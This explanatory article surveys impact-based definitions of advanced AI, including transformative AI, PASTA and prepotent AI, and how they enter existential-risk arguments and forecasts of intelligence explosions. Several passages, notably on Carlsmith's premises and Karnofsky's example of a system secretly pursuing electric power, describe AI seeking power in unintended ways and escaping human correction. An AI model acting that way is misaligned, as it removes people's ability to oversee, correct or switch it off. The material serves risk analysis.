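# Impact-based definitions of advanced AI in risk arguments: transformative AI, prepotent AI and related terms

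## Why define advanced AI by its effects instead of its intelligence?

An impact-based definition of advanced artificial intelligence identifies a system by what it does or could do to the world, and leaves open how the system thinks. The best-known example is "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Other definitions cover AI that could automate scientific research, AI that could do most of the work people now do through a computer, and "prepotent AI", which would change the Earth in ways that no group of people could stop. The terms come mostly from writers on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its long-term prospects. These writers wanted to say which systems worried them without first settling what intelligence is.

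### The older terms

The older vocabulary compares machines with human minds. Its central term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can, but definitions vary widely. Sun (2025), in *agi (disambiguation)*, traces the term to 2002, when the researcher Ben Goertzel wanted a title for a book. Goertzel's definition required some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was built. A few years later Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who had helped Goertzel popularise the term, dropped the self-understanding requirement and defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

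High-level machine intelligence is a related term with at least two meanings. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) quotes a definition under which the machine can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes a survey of AI researchers that used a much harder standard, under which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined another term, superintelligence, in 2014 as an intellect that far outdoes humans in virtually every domain of interest. He left open how it would work inside and whether it would be conscious.

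Small changes in wording can shift forecasts of advanced AI by decades. In expert surveys, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people is 2047, but the even-odds date for full automation of labour, which sounds like much the same thing, is 2116. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites these figures in a study of why the same system can meet one definition and fail a rival one. A phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort.

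Aguilera Briones used five families of definition to test the claim that present systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions that count task performance. It failed under definitions drawn from human psychometric testing and under those that measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions it remained undecided, because there was too little evidence about machines replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight now. The disagreement among them is harder to dismiss, because the definitions measure different quantities.

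In September 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) pointed out that neither man had given a definition or a test, and that the field has no generally accepted test. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The benchmark's makers warn that even a saturated score is not proof of AGI.

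Experts also disagree about whether AGI already exists. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could take on an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term, thinks today's models still fall short because a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn. Further test results seem unlikely to settle their disagreement.

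### A risk argument in five steps

None of this would matter much for safety if arguments about risk could do without the word. To see how far they can, take the argument in its barest form:

1. People will build an AI system of the kind in question.
2. The system will be able to cause great harm.
3. It will pursue ends that nobody intended, or people will misuse it or let it run badly.
4. People will deploy it all the same, and will fail to correct it when things go wrong.
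5. The result will be a catastrophe.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a much fuller version, with six premises about the years up to 2070: (1) building the systems will become possible and affordable; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do damage on the order of a trillion dollars; (5) this will grow until humanity has permanently lost control; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Premises 1 and 2 correspond to step 1, premises 3 to 5 to steps 3 and 4, and premise 6 to step 5. Carlsmith put the probability that all six are true at about 5%, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%.

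Step 2 is missing from that list because Carlsmith builds it into his description of the systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. He uses "intelligence" as a loose label for abilities like planning and learning, and says that very little depends on it. His description still includes two features of how the systems work. They make and carry out plans, and their picture of the world includes what they would gain from power over people. He can't easily drop these features because his version of step 3 is about systems that seek power as a means to their own objectives.

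*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) reduces the case to two premises, in which the key term is "powerful": AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The first premise covers steps 1 and 2, and the second covers everything else in a single conditional.

Step 3 can come true in several ways. The one that gets the most attention is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues ends that its developers or users did not intend. Developers train modern systems by trial and error, rewarding good results, instead of programming their aims directly, so a system may learn aims that its developers did not have in mind. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), imagines a system that gets a good score in training whenever it gains control of more electric power, because that tends to go along with technical progress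 or making money. The system starts to aim at electric power directly, and nobody notices the difference until it has become quite powerful. Step 3 can also come true through misuse, when a system does something terrible because its user wants it to, or through carelessness, when a system does damage without having any unintended aim.

The traditional version of the argument uses "AGI" or "superintelligence" in its first three steps. In step 1, the term names what people will build. In step 2, the system's intelligence is the reason for the danger, since people would struggle to control something more intelligent than themselves. Step 3 relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, nobody can assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine will be good. The last two steps hardly depend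 on the term, except that a more intelligent system may be harder to correct.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. They find loss of control plausible for general intelligence, meaning a greater degree of the human kind, and the orthogonality thesis plausible for instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at finding means to a given end. A generally intelligent agent could presumably reflect on its goals and revise them, as people sometimes do, while a purely instrumental one, like a chess program, may never consider anything outside its task. If the premises use different senses, the conclusion does not follow. Häggström (2021) defended the standard argument in reply, though he agreed that their reconstruction captures an important part of how researchers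 think about the risk.

Whoever is right, someone who can state step 2 without mentioning intelligence has one fewer claim to defend. Müller and Cannon also accept that instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people design or use it badly, so their objection leaves much of step 3 intact.

### Two reasons for changing the terms

Writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Karnofsky wanted to know which developments would affect the most people most deeply, so he compared AI with the largest transitions in history. He thought AI might match them while lacking many human abilities. A system that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments to test them might be enough. Requiring the full range of human abilities would have excluded such systems. It would also have distorted forecasts, since Karnofsky took early dates seriously partly because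 he saw many paths to transformative AI, not all of which involve copying most of what a brain does. He also wanted to set aside the debate about machine consciousness. In 2021 he wrote that he hoped to shed some of the "unnecessary baggage" of the debate over AGI, since something narrower would be plenty to make this century the most important in history.

Critch and Krueger, in a research agenda on preventing human extinction, objected instead that a system could be dangerous without most of the skills in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, though the concept is convenient for showing that AI could in principle be dangerous. Bostrom's argument that nobody could stop a superintelligence also seemed to them to assume that the system would behave roughly like a rational agent, choosing its actions to further its goals, and they did not want to rely on that assumption. Their example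 is a virus that kills a large animal. The virus is not more intelligent than its host in any natural sense. It only has to get past the immune system, and it kills the host as a side effect of copying itself.

Critch describes prepotence as a weaker property than human-level AI, AGI or superintelligence. That is fair for the mental abilities it requires, but its requirements for a system's effects are very strict. For example, an AGI that people could reliably switch off would not be prepotent.

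### Internals, tests and effects

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, sort definitions of AGI into three classes. The first concerns a system's internals, such as whether it really understands cause and effect, or reasons and plans as people do. Goertzel's criterion of self-understanding is an example. These properties are hard to observe. The second concerns behaviour in controlled settings, which in practice means benchmark scores. These are easy to check, but developers can train a system to beat a benchmark without making it useful for much else.

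The remaining class concerns effects on the world. Narayanan and Kapoor place OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", in this class. They argue that it describes the state of the world rather than a property of the system. For instance, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people allow it to run large experiments on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such definitions are useful in practice, because nobody can tell the effects in advance. The label "AGI" therefore doesn't determine a definition's class, and some definitions don't fit neatly into any class. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, for example, is closest to the behavioural class because it concerns performance, but it doesn't include a test.

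Definitions by effects can refer to actual or potential effects, and Karnofsky offers one of each. His short definition covers AI that "precipitates" a great transition, so no system meets it until the transition has happened. His longer definition includes, among other things, AI "capable of" doing the work in most jobs at roughly the cost of employing people, so a system could meet it without being deployed. He notes that neither definition strictly implies the other. OpenAI's wording could be read either way, since "outperform" might mean that the machines are already doing the work or only that they could.

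A technology's potential effect becomes actual through diffusion, the spread of the technology into real use. Besides buying the machines, companies have to turn the technology into products, train their staff and reorganise the work, and governments may have to change the law. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Under an actual-effect definition, we can therefore say with confidence whether a system qualifies, but only late in the process. A potential-effect definition can let us classify a system in time to act, but it requires a forecast of what would happen once people had put the system to use.

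### Linking premises

Suppose health officials define a "great killer" as any disease that kills at least a million people a year. Tuberculosis and heart disease both qualify. From the label alone, an official can infer only the death toll. To argue that great killers call for quarantine, the official must also claim that they spread from person to person, which is true of tuberculosis but not of heart disease.

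That further claim is a linking premise, meaning a claim that connects "this system meets the definition" to "this system is dangerous" in an argument about AI risk. Its place in the argument depends on the definition. Someone who starts from AGI must first explain, at step 2, how ability at intellectual tasks turns into power over the world. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize this point by distinguishing capability, the capacity to solve given tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which depends on what people let the system do.

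Defining AI by its effects supplies much of step 2, because AI that can remake an economy can presumably wreck one, though even that is an inference. It does not help establish step 3. The steam engine helped to transform the world without pursuing any goals, so the claim that AI will have a comparable impact does not show whether it will be misaligned or misused. If the definition is based on potential effects, the argument also needs a premise about diffusion, namely that people will give the system enough to do, in enough places, for the harm to be large.

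## What counts as transformative AI?

In 2016, Karnofsky roughly defined transformative AI as AI that "precipitates" a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He chose those two events because he thought they permanently changed the nature of civilisation. Two such transitions had happened in the last 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300, so he thought it a mistake to dismiss a third as impossible. He admitted that this definition leaves a great deal to judgement, so he added a longer one, which counts AI as transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions. These concern science, jobs, and technologies such as surveillance and weapons.

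### Science, jobs and surveillance

To fit the science description, AI must be able to perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing another technology. That technology must also be one that "ultimately becomes widely credited" as the main driver of a transition on the required scale. Someone could test the first condition today, but only later generations can judge the second. Suppose that in 2030 an AI system designs a very cheap source of energy without human help. Whether the system was transformative would depend on how cheap energy changed the world over the following decades and on how people assigned the credit. If historians decided that better batteries mattered more, the system would not fit the description, even though its abilities would be the same.

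The word "unaided" refers to what the AI could do alone. Karnofsky thought human scientists might well keep working with such systems and make faster progress that way. He stressed the hypothetical ability to distinguish these systems clearly from the AI of 2016.

The jobs description covers AI that can perform the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or behind more than half of the world's wages. The AI must do so unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. Whether it qualifies doesn't depend on later history. Because wages are so unequal, a system could meet only one of the two tests. Software that did the work of well-paid office staff in rich countries might pass the wage test while most of the world's jobs, many of them on farms and in shops, remained beyond it.

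Karnofsky also specified that he meant jobs and wages as they stood in 2016. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) points out that people have probably already automated more than 80% of the tasks that humans performed in 1800. A definition that counts "80% of human tasks" without giving a year could therefore fit the present economy, or might never be met because people keep moving on to new tasks.

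The remaining description covers surveillance, autonomous weapons and other technology with AI at its centre, if it becomes the main driver of a transition on the required scale. Here AI is itself the technology that transforms the world, whereas in the science description it invents that technology. Karnofsky imagined AI that sharply reduces the labour needed to interpret large amounts of surveillance data, and said that whether it would count depended on the details of how things played out. The same software could therefore be transformative AI if a government used it to remake the political order, but not if it was used without that effect.

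AI could meet one of Karnofsky's two definitions without meeting the other. If a company built AI that could do most jobs and governments banned it the next day, that AI would fit the jobs description without causing any transition. AI might also speed up research enough to start a new industrial revolution while still needing people for one essential step, such as handling delicate samples. It would then meet the rough definition but arguably none of the three descriptions in the longer one. Karnofsky thought AI that met the longer definition would "quite likely" meet the rough one too, and he used the longer one when he made forecasts.

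### How large is "comparable"?

Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* (2019) that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, often by imagining something much too small. He attributed this partly to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to a far smaller change.

To show the scale of change he had in mind, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than any that followed the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the "2nd and 3rd industrial revolutions" that people presuppose when they talk of a fourth. By this standard, AI that had as much impact as the Scientific Revolution would not be transformative. This is slightly at odds with Karnofsky's 2016 text, which gives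 a speed-up of science comparable to the Scientific Revolution as one example of what transformative AI might bring.

Muehlhauser added in a footnote that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect to see the full impact within its forecast period, but thought there was a decent chance that the impact would be more or less "locked in" by then. This considerably broadens the meaning of "precipitates", because AI could count as transformative before its effects appear if they are already bound to come. Applying the definition this way requires someone to judge whether those effects are inevitable.

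### Cotra's growth version

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as software with at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the industrial revolution had. She measured that impact by economic growth. By her figures, world output grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. By analogy, transformative AI is software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster than it does now, assuming people use it wherever it would be profitable.

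The arithmetic shows how demanding this is. If output grows at a yearly rate *g*, it doubles after ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years:

- At 3% a year, roughly the recent rate, the world economy doubles in about 23 years.
- At 30% a year, it doubles in about 2.6 years.

Cotra rounded the doubling times at 3% and 30% growth to 25 years and two and a half years when she described the definition to Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. Over a decade, 3% growth makes the economy about a third larger, while 30% growth makes it nearly fourteen times larger. If the present rate is closer to 2%, the threshold falls to 20%, and output still doubles in under four years. Cotra called this a very extreme standard and noted that most economists think even 6% a year is implausible this century.

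What counts as transformative depends a good deal on her decision to compare ratios of growth rates. The industrial revolution added less than one percentage point to annual growth, so someone who compared percentage points would call AI transformative if it raised growth from 3% to 4%. The ratio seems closer to what Karnofsky and Muehlhauser had in mind, because the doubling time of the world economy fell from about 700 years to about 70, but the history is consistent with either measure.

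Cotra's wording also varied. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, quotes her definition as software that "causes" the acceleration, and says that this had apparently become the standard definition. In a later interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she spoke of systems "capable of causing" it, which could include a system that nobody uses. Kokotajlo thinks growth is overrated as a measure, partly because AI might take over before growth speeds up.

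### From an effect back to a machine

Filan suggested to Cotra that a definition based on impact says very little about what the program looks like or does. She agreed that it lacked concreteness but said this was a necessary tradeoff for a useful definition. Open Philanthropy wanted to refer to whatever could be extremely good or extremely bad about AI progress without first having to argue about whether it would be one program or many, or whether it could love.

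But she could not forecast an effect directly, so she asked when a project could afford the computation needed to train a single "transformative model", meaning one trained system that would bring about the transition if people ran many copies of it everywhere. She started with a virtual human that could do what a remote worker does, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She thought such a system would be enough for the transition, and perhaps slightly more than necessary. She then used the human brain and its evolution to estimate how much computation the training might take, and her estimates ranged over about 22 orders of magnitude.

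A 2022 summary by the research group Epoch AI puts the resulting probabilities of transformative AI at about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra told Filan that the real date could be earlier, if several specialised systems together had the same effect, or later, if developers could afford the computation but lacked suitable training data.

According to a footnote in Epoch AI's summary, those dates depend mostly on the comparison with the brain, which Cotra would probably have used even under a somewhat different definition of transformative AI. So although she defines transformative AI by its effects, her forecast is mostly about when developers could afford to train a machine roughly as capable as a person. The forecast assumes that such a machine would make the economy grow ten times faster, and the brain-based estimates don't test that assumption.

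### Has software already qualified?

The philosopher Magnus Vinding thinks the term "transformative AI" is too vague to forecast. The world economy nearly tripled between about 1760 and 1840, the period some historians give for the industrial revolution, and grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. During the later period, one superpower collapsed, another rose, and states founded the United Nations and the European Union. Computers were essential to much of this, so Vinding argues that it is hard to deny that existing software has already had an impact as profound as the industrial revolution.

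One answer is that Vinding compares total growth, whereas Cotra compares changes in the rate of growth. Vinding's figures imply average growth of about 1.4% a year from 1760 to 1840 and 4.3% in the later period, roughly a threefold acceleration and well short of tenfold. The 1.4% is higher than the 1% that Cotra gives for the years after 1850, so they evidently use different estimates of early growth, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the precise multiple. The growth version therefore excludes the software of the last century, even if the rough definition does not.

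Vinding has two separate objections to the growth version, though. The smaller is that economic growth has many causes, so if it sped up tenfold while software's share of the economy stayed constant, it would be unclear whether software had caused the acceleration. The more serious is that the growth version leaves out much of what people fear. AI could gradually take over the running of society and fix its values permanently even if the world economy grew by only 1% a year for the next 150 years, ending up a little more than four times its present size. The growth version would not count this AI as transformative, because growth would not have accelerated.

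In reply, Karnofsky agreed that "transformative AI" is quite vague and that he couldn't just give the term to superforecasters, who excel at predicting events with clear outcomes. He still thought it pointed at something important, and he knew of no better way to do so. He liked Cotra's version, including a footnote in which she allows that AI could be transformative without literally making growth behave as described. On his blog, Cold Takes, he had mostly used a looser definition, which *Forecasting Transformative AI* gives as AI powerful enough to bring about a "new, qualitatively different future". He expected his discussion of particular technologies, such as AI that automates science, to make the meaning clear.

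Vinding was not satisfied. He asked why anyone would estimate the year transformative AI will arrive, or give it a 10% chance of arriving within 15 years, if the concept doesn't suit forecasts with a clear outcome.

He seems right that such a percentage is less informative than it looks. Two people might give 10% and 50% while expecting exactly the same events, because they differ over what would count. Cotra's footnote does not help, since it includes the slow cases only by dropping the number that made her version precise. But the vagueness matters little if the future turns out to be extreme, because nobody would dispute that an economy doubling every three years counts. People would disagree about a middling future in which growth rose to, say, 6% and AI did much of the world's office work, which is not a remote possibility.

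### Irreversible change as the test

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) could include Vinding's slow scenario. They noticed that people were using "transformative" for anything from the effects of electricity to a new industrial revolution, and that some applied it to AI already in use. They suggested that these changes are all irreversible. Under their broad definition, AI is transformative if it leads to irreversible change in some important domain or aspect of society.

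Irreversibility alone sets a low bar. One of their illustrations is the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout dates from 1878 and has survived because so many people already use it. They therefore grade changes along three dimensions:

- **Generality** is how many aspects of life a change affects.
- **Fundamentality** is how far it reaches into the basic ways in which people live, work and organise themselves.
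- **Extremity** is how large the change is over a short period.

Nuclear weapons score high on the last two, since they suddenly and permanently changed conflict between great powers, but they affected far fewer areas of life than electricity did. The agricultural and industrial revolutions score very high on all three.

From this they drew two main levels. AI is "transformative" if it changes society about as much as a single general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the internal combustion engine. It is "radically transformative" if the change is as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The later published version of the paper adds a third level, "narrowly transformative", for AI that mainly changes one sector, such as warfare. Its wording is also more cautious. It refers to AI's *potential* to bring about *practically* irreversible change, so a system could qualify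 before the change happens and without proof that reversal is strictly impossible.

The grading is useful, but its terms can confuse readers. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" is Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's "radically transformative AI", and their plain "transformative AI" covers changes on the scale of electricity, which Muehlhauser wanted to exclude. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted policy researchers to pay more attention to this lower level, because past radical transformations began with merely transformative technologies, such as domesticated plants and steam power. They thought it very unlikely that radically transformative AI would appear without such a forerunner. They also conceded that, under any grading based on what happens to society, people can only guess in advance which systems belong at which level.

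### How economists use the term

Economists have since adopted the term and changed its meaning again. The 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues credits Karnofsky with a definition that requires the transition to happen much faster than the earlier revolutions did, but his 2016 definitions contain no such condition. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) uses a numerical threshold. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports, it covers AI that increases the growth of total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) by at least three to five times its historical averages. This measure differs from Cotra's, and the multiple is much lower.

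Other definitions return to comparing machines with people. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they asked contributors to a 2025 conference to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, uses this phrase to mean millions of systems that match or surpass the brightest people in virtually every intellectual field and work 10 to 100 times faster. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) requires machines that perform every economically valuable task better than humans, which is stricter than many definitions of AGI. It also says the exact definition "may be somewhat fuzzy".

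| Version | What qualifies | When someone could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, rough | Brings about a transition as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | After the transition |
| Karnofsky, jobs | Can do the tasks behind most jobs, or over half of wages, as of 2016 | On testing the system and its costs |
| Cotra | Makes the world economy grow ten times faster | After growth speeds up, or earlier by forecast |
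| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, lower level | Changes society about as much as electricity did | After the change, or earlier by forecast |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Raises productivity growth by three to five times historical averages | After some years of statistics |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Does every economically valuable task better than people | On testing the system |

Definitions of transformative AI differ enough to mislead readers. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. At Cotra's 30% annual growth rate, an economy would grow that much in little more than a year.

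### What an argument gains from the label

Once it is shown that AI will be transformative in Karnofsky's sense, an argument about risk needs no separate case that the stakes are high. Such AI would bring about a change comparable to the industrial revolution, which altered how long people live, how they are governed and how they fight.

The label also tends to support earlier dates, because AI can qualify through any of several routes, such as research, ordinary jobs or surveillance. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is therefore at least as high as the chance for the most likely route. Suppose three routes each have a 5% chance of success by 2036. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, if they are independent, but only 5% if they all succeed or fail together. The truth is probably in between, because a general advance in machine learning would help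 with all three. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, with moderate confidence. He was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would support at least 1%. Part of his evidence was a survey about machines able to do most human professions, which he considered mostly harder to achieve than transformative AI.

Under this broad definition, AI can count as transformative whether or not it makes plans or has goals, which matters when the term is used in a risk argument. Suppose there is a 60% chance of transformative AI by some date, but in a third of those cases the change comes from surveillance tools that officials operate themselves. An argument about machines pursuing unintended goals then applies to cases with a total probability of at most 40%. It would be a mistake to use the broad definition to forecast the date and then assess the danger by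 considering only one kind of system.

Even if AI changes society permanently, people may still be able to correct or switch off individual systems. Similarly, nobody could undo the industrial revolution, but engineers could redesign a dangerous boiler and parliaments could pass factory laws. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI doesn't specify whether people can correct or switch off the systems.

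The definition also doesn't specify how fast the transition must happen. He wrote that AI might transform the economy "possibly quickly", but a transition that took a century would still qualify. Cotra's version specifies how fast the economy must end up growing, but not how many years it may take to get there. With decades to adjust, people could find out which systems behave badly and replace them before relying on them for everything. A five-year transition would leave little time for that.

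## What follows if AI can automate science and technology?

Under the science description in Karnofsky's 2016 definition, nobody can classify a system until people agree which technology drove a transition. In 2021 Karnofsky described a similar kind of AI without that condition. He used the name PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for AI that can take over essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. This is a potential-effect definition, so AI could meet it before making any discoveries.

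Several systems can meet the definition jointly. Karnofsky imagined some AIs that write papers or design manufacturing processes, others that judge whether a paper is original or contains errors, and "manager" AIs that divide up the work. He did not particularly expect anyone to plan this combination. Developers might improve each system because it earned revenue on its own, until some set of them could do all the research work that used to require a person. An evaluator who tested the systems one at a time might then find that none of them qualified, even though they did together.

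The definition is less clear about physical work. Karnofsky's examples are mostly tasks a researcher could do at a desk, such as writing instructions for an experiment. But research also includes physical tasks, such as handling cells and assembling telescopes. If those count, PASTA needs capable robots as well. The word "essentially" allows for a few exceptions, but these matter a great deal if the rest of the work has to wait for them.

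### More ideas, more researchers, more ideas

Karnofsky thinks PASTA could cause an explosion in technology because it would remove a shortage of researchers. Computers already contribute to research, but people still have to do part of the work, and the human population grows slowly. A laboratory that makes a discovery may be able to hire a few more scientists with the proceeds. If AI systems did the research and found a way to run themselves with half the computing power, their owner could run twice as many on the same chips almost immediately. The larger group would have more ideas, including ideas for making still more AI researchers.

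Karnofsky thinks that being as good as humans at making more PASTA systems could be enough for this loop, even if the systems never become more intelligent than people. He also mentions that they might edit their own minds and set off an "intelligence explosion".

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Economists have a standard way to model research of this kind. Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed stock of chips, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then:

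growth rate of *S* = *c* × *L*^λ × *S*^(−β)

Here *c* is a constant, and the exponent λ (lambda) is the return to research labour. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress; if λ is lower, progress less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves.

Once AI does all the research, *L* rises in proportion to *S*, because software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips. Replacing *L* with *S* gives:

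growth rate of *S* = *c* × *S*^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as software improves. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. Suppose that λ is 1 and that software takes one year to double for the first time:

| β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes about 0.71 times as long | 2.6 years |
| 1 | Takes just as long | 4 years |
| 2 | Takes twice as long | 15 years |

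When β is 0.5, the growth rate is proportional to the square root of *S*, so every doubling of software makes growth about 1.41 times faster. The doubling times shrink so quickly that their total never exceeds about 3.4 years, however many doublings there are. Real software cannot improve without limit, so the equation must stop applying before then. When β is 2, better software still produces more research labour, but the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the labour does. The loop that Karnofsky describes therefore operates in all three cases but leads to an explosion only when β is 0.5.

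*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, reviews estimates from several areas of software. They generally suggest that doubling research effort more than doubles performance or efficiency (λ > β). The paper still gives only roughly even odds that AI-driven software research would accelerate. It also argues for a lot of room for improvement, since by some measures language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does.

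Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates this kind of growth model. The results depend on how much full automation speeds up software progress at the start, how the returns to research change, how much parallel researchers get in one another's way, and how far software is from its limits. In a summary of the paper, Davidson and Houlden guess there is about a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. These estimates count only gains from software, but measure them against the recent pace of progress from software and hardware together.

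*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that such claims rest on weak data and badly specified models. It finds some evidence that returns are high enough for acceleration, but considers this evidence highly uncertain and recommends targeted experiments. Its caution seems fair, because the answer depends on whether λ/β is above or below 1, and modest errors could move an estimate across that threshold. With β at 0.5, for example, growth would slow down if λ were 0.4 instead of 1.

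### Work left to people

The equation assumes that AI does all the research. Suppose instead that every project requires a fixed mix of 90% automated work and 10% human work. If a project used to take 100 weeks and AI now does its share instantly, the project still takes 10 weeks. That is ten times as fast, and further improvements in the AI can't make it any faster. In general, if people do a share *h* of the work at their old pace, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/*h*. The limit is twofold if people do half the work, and a hundredfold if they do 1%.

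The same arithmetic applies to time spent waiting. A cell culture may take weeks to grow whether a person or an AI runs it, and a drug trial has to run long enough for side effects to appear. Because PASTA automates only human activities, these waits might still limit progress even if automation were complete.

Real research doesn't require fixed proportions of inputs, though. Scientists with plenty of computing power but few lab technicians can run more simulations and fewer experiments. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' overall output under all his economic models. Some of his colleagues disagree.

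Participants in a discussion of Kwa's note connected it to fixed proportions. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and useful code had to keep pace with everything else, code output could at most double. An eightfold rise therefore suggests either that the proportions are flexible or that much of the extra code is worth less. One participant described seeing less valuable code in product development, where easier coding let the team test more ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

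### Does automation imply a particular speed?

Vinding, who found "transformative AI" too vague to forecast, made a similar complaint about PASTA. The definition refers to speeding up science but doesn't specify by how much, so a slight acceleration would satisfy it. He also denied that full automation must speed science up a lot. Scientists of the past might say that we have already automated the vast majority of science, since machines now do most of the calculation, illustration and simulation. Growth did not explode as a result. Moving from 90% to 99% automation could likewise take years, with growth continuing at a familiar and fairly steady rate. Vinding thought such a gradual transition quite likely.

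Karnofsky replied that some degree of automation would make scientific progress dramatically faster than ever before. He did not consider this self-evident and agreed that his articles had not tightly proved it. His reasons were the feedback loop, projections of how long-run growth might change once population no longer limited it, and the potential of particular technologies that might result.

If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, automating 99% of them instead of 90% raises the maximum speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold. This supports Karnofsky's argument, because the last few tasks matter far more than the earlier ones did, and past automation is a poor guide to the effect of automating them. But if going from 90% to 99% took thirty years, the maximum pace would rise by only about 8% a year, and some of that gain might go into overcoming harder problems. People may also find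 new tasks for themselves. So Vinding is right that the definition does not imply an explosion, even if his comparison with earlier automation understates how different the final stage could be.

### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the numbers that Karnofsky's definition lacks, starting with the growth of research effort. Human effort grows by about 4% a year. AI effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold and the hardware available to run it grows about 2.5-fold. This faster growth has little effect on total effort while AI contributes only a small part of it. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, which will probably happen within two decades according to the paper, total effort will start to grow at roughly AI's rate.

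The paper then estimates that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would take about a 600-fold increase in research effort over the decade, or a little more than nine doublings. This allows for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating each other's work. In the paper's conservative case, companies can no longer scale up training, and there is no accelerating software feedback loop. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. By the same model, that would produce more than three hundred years of progress.

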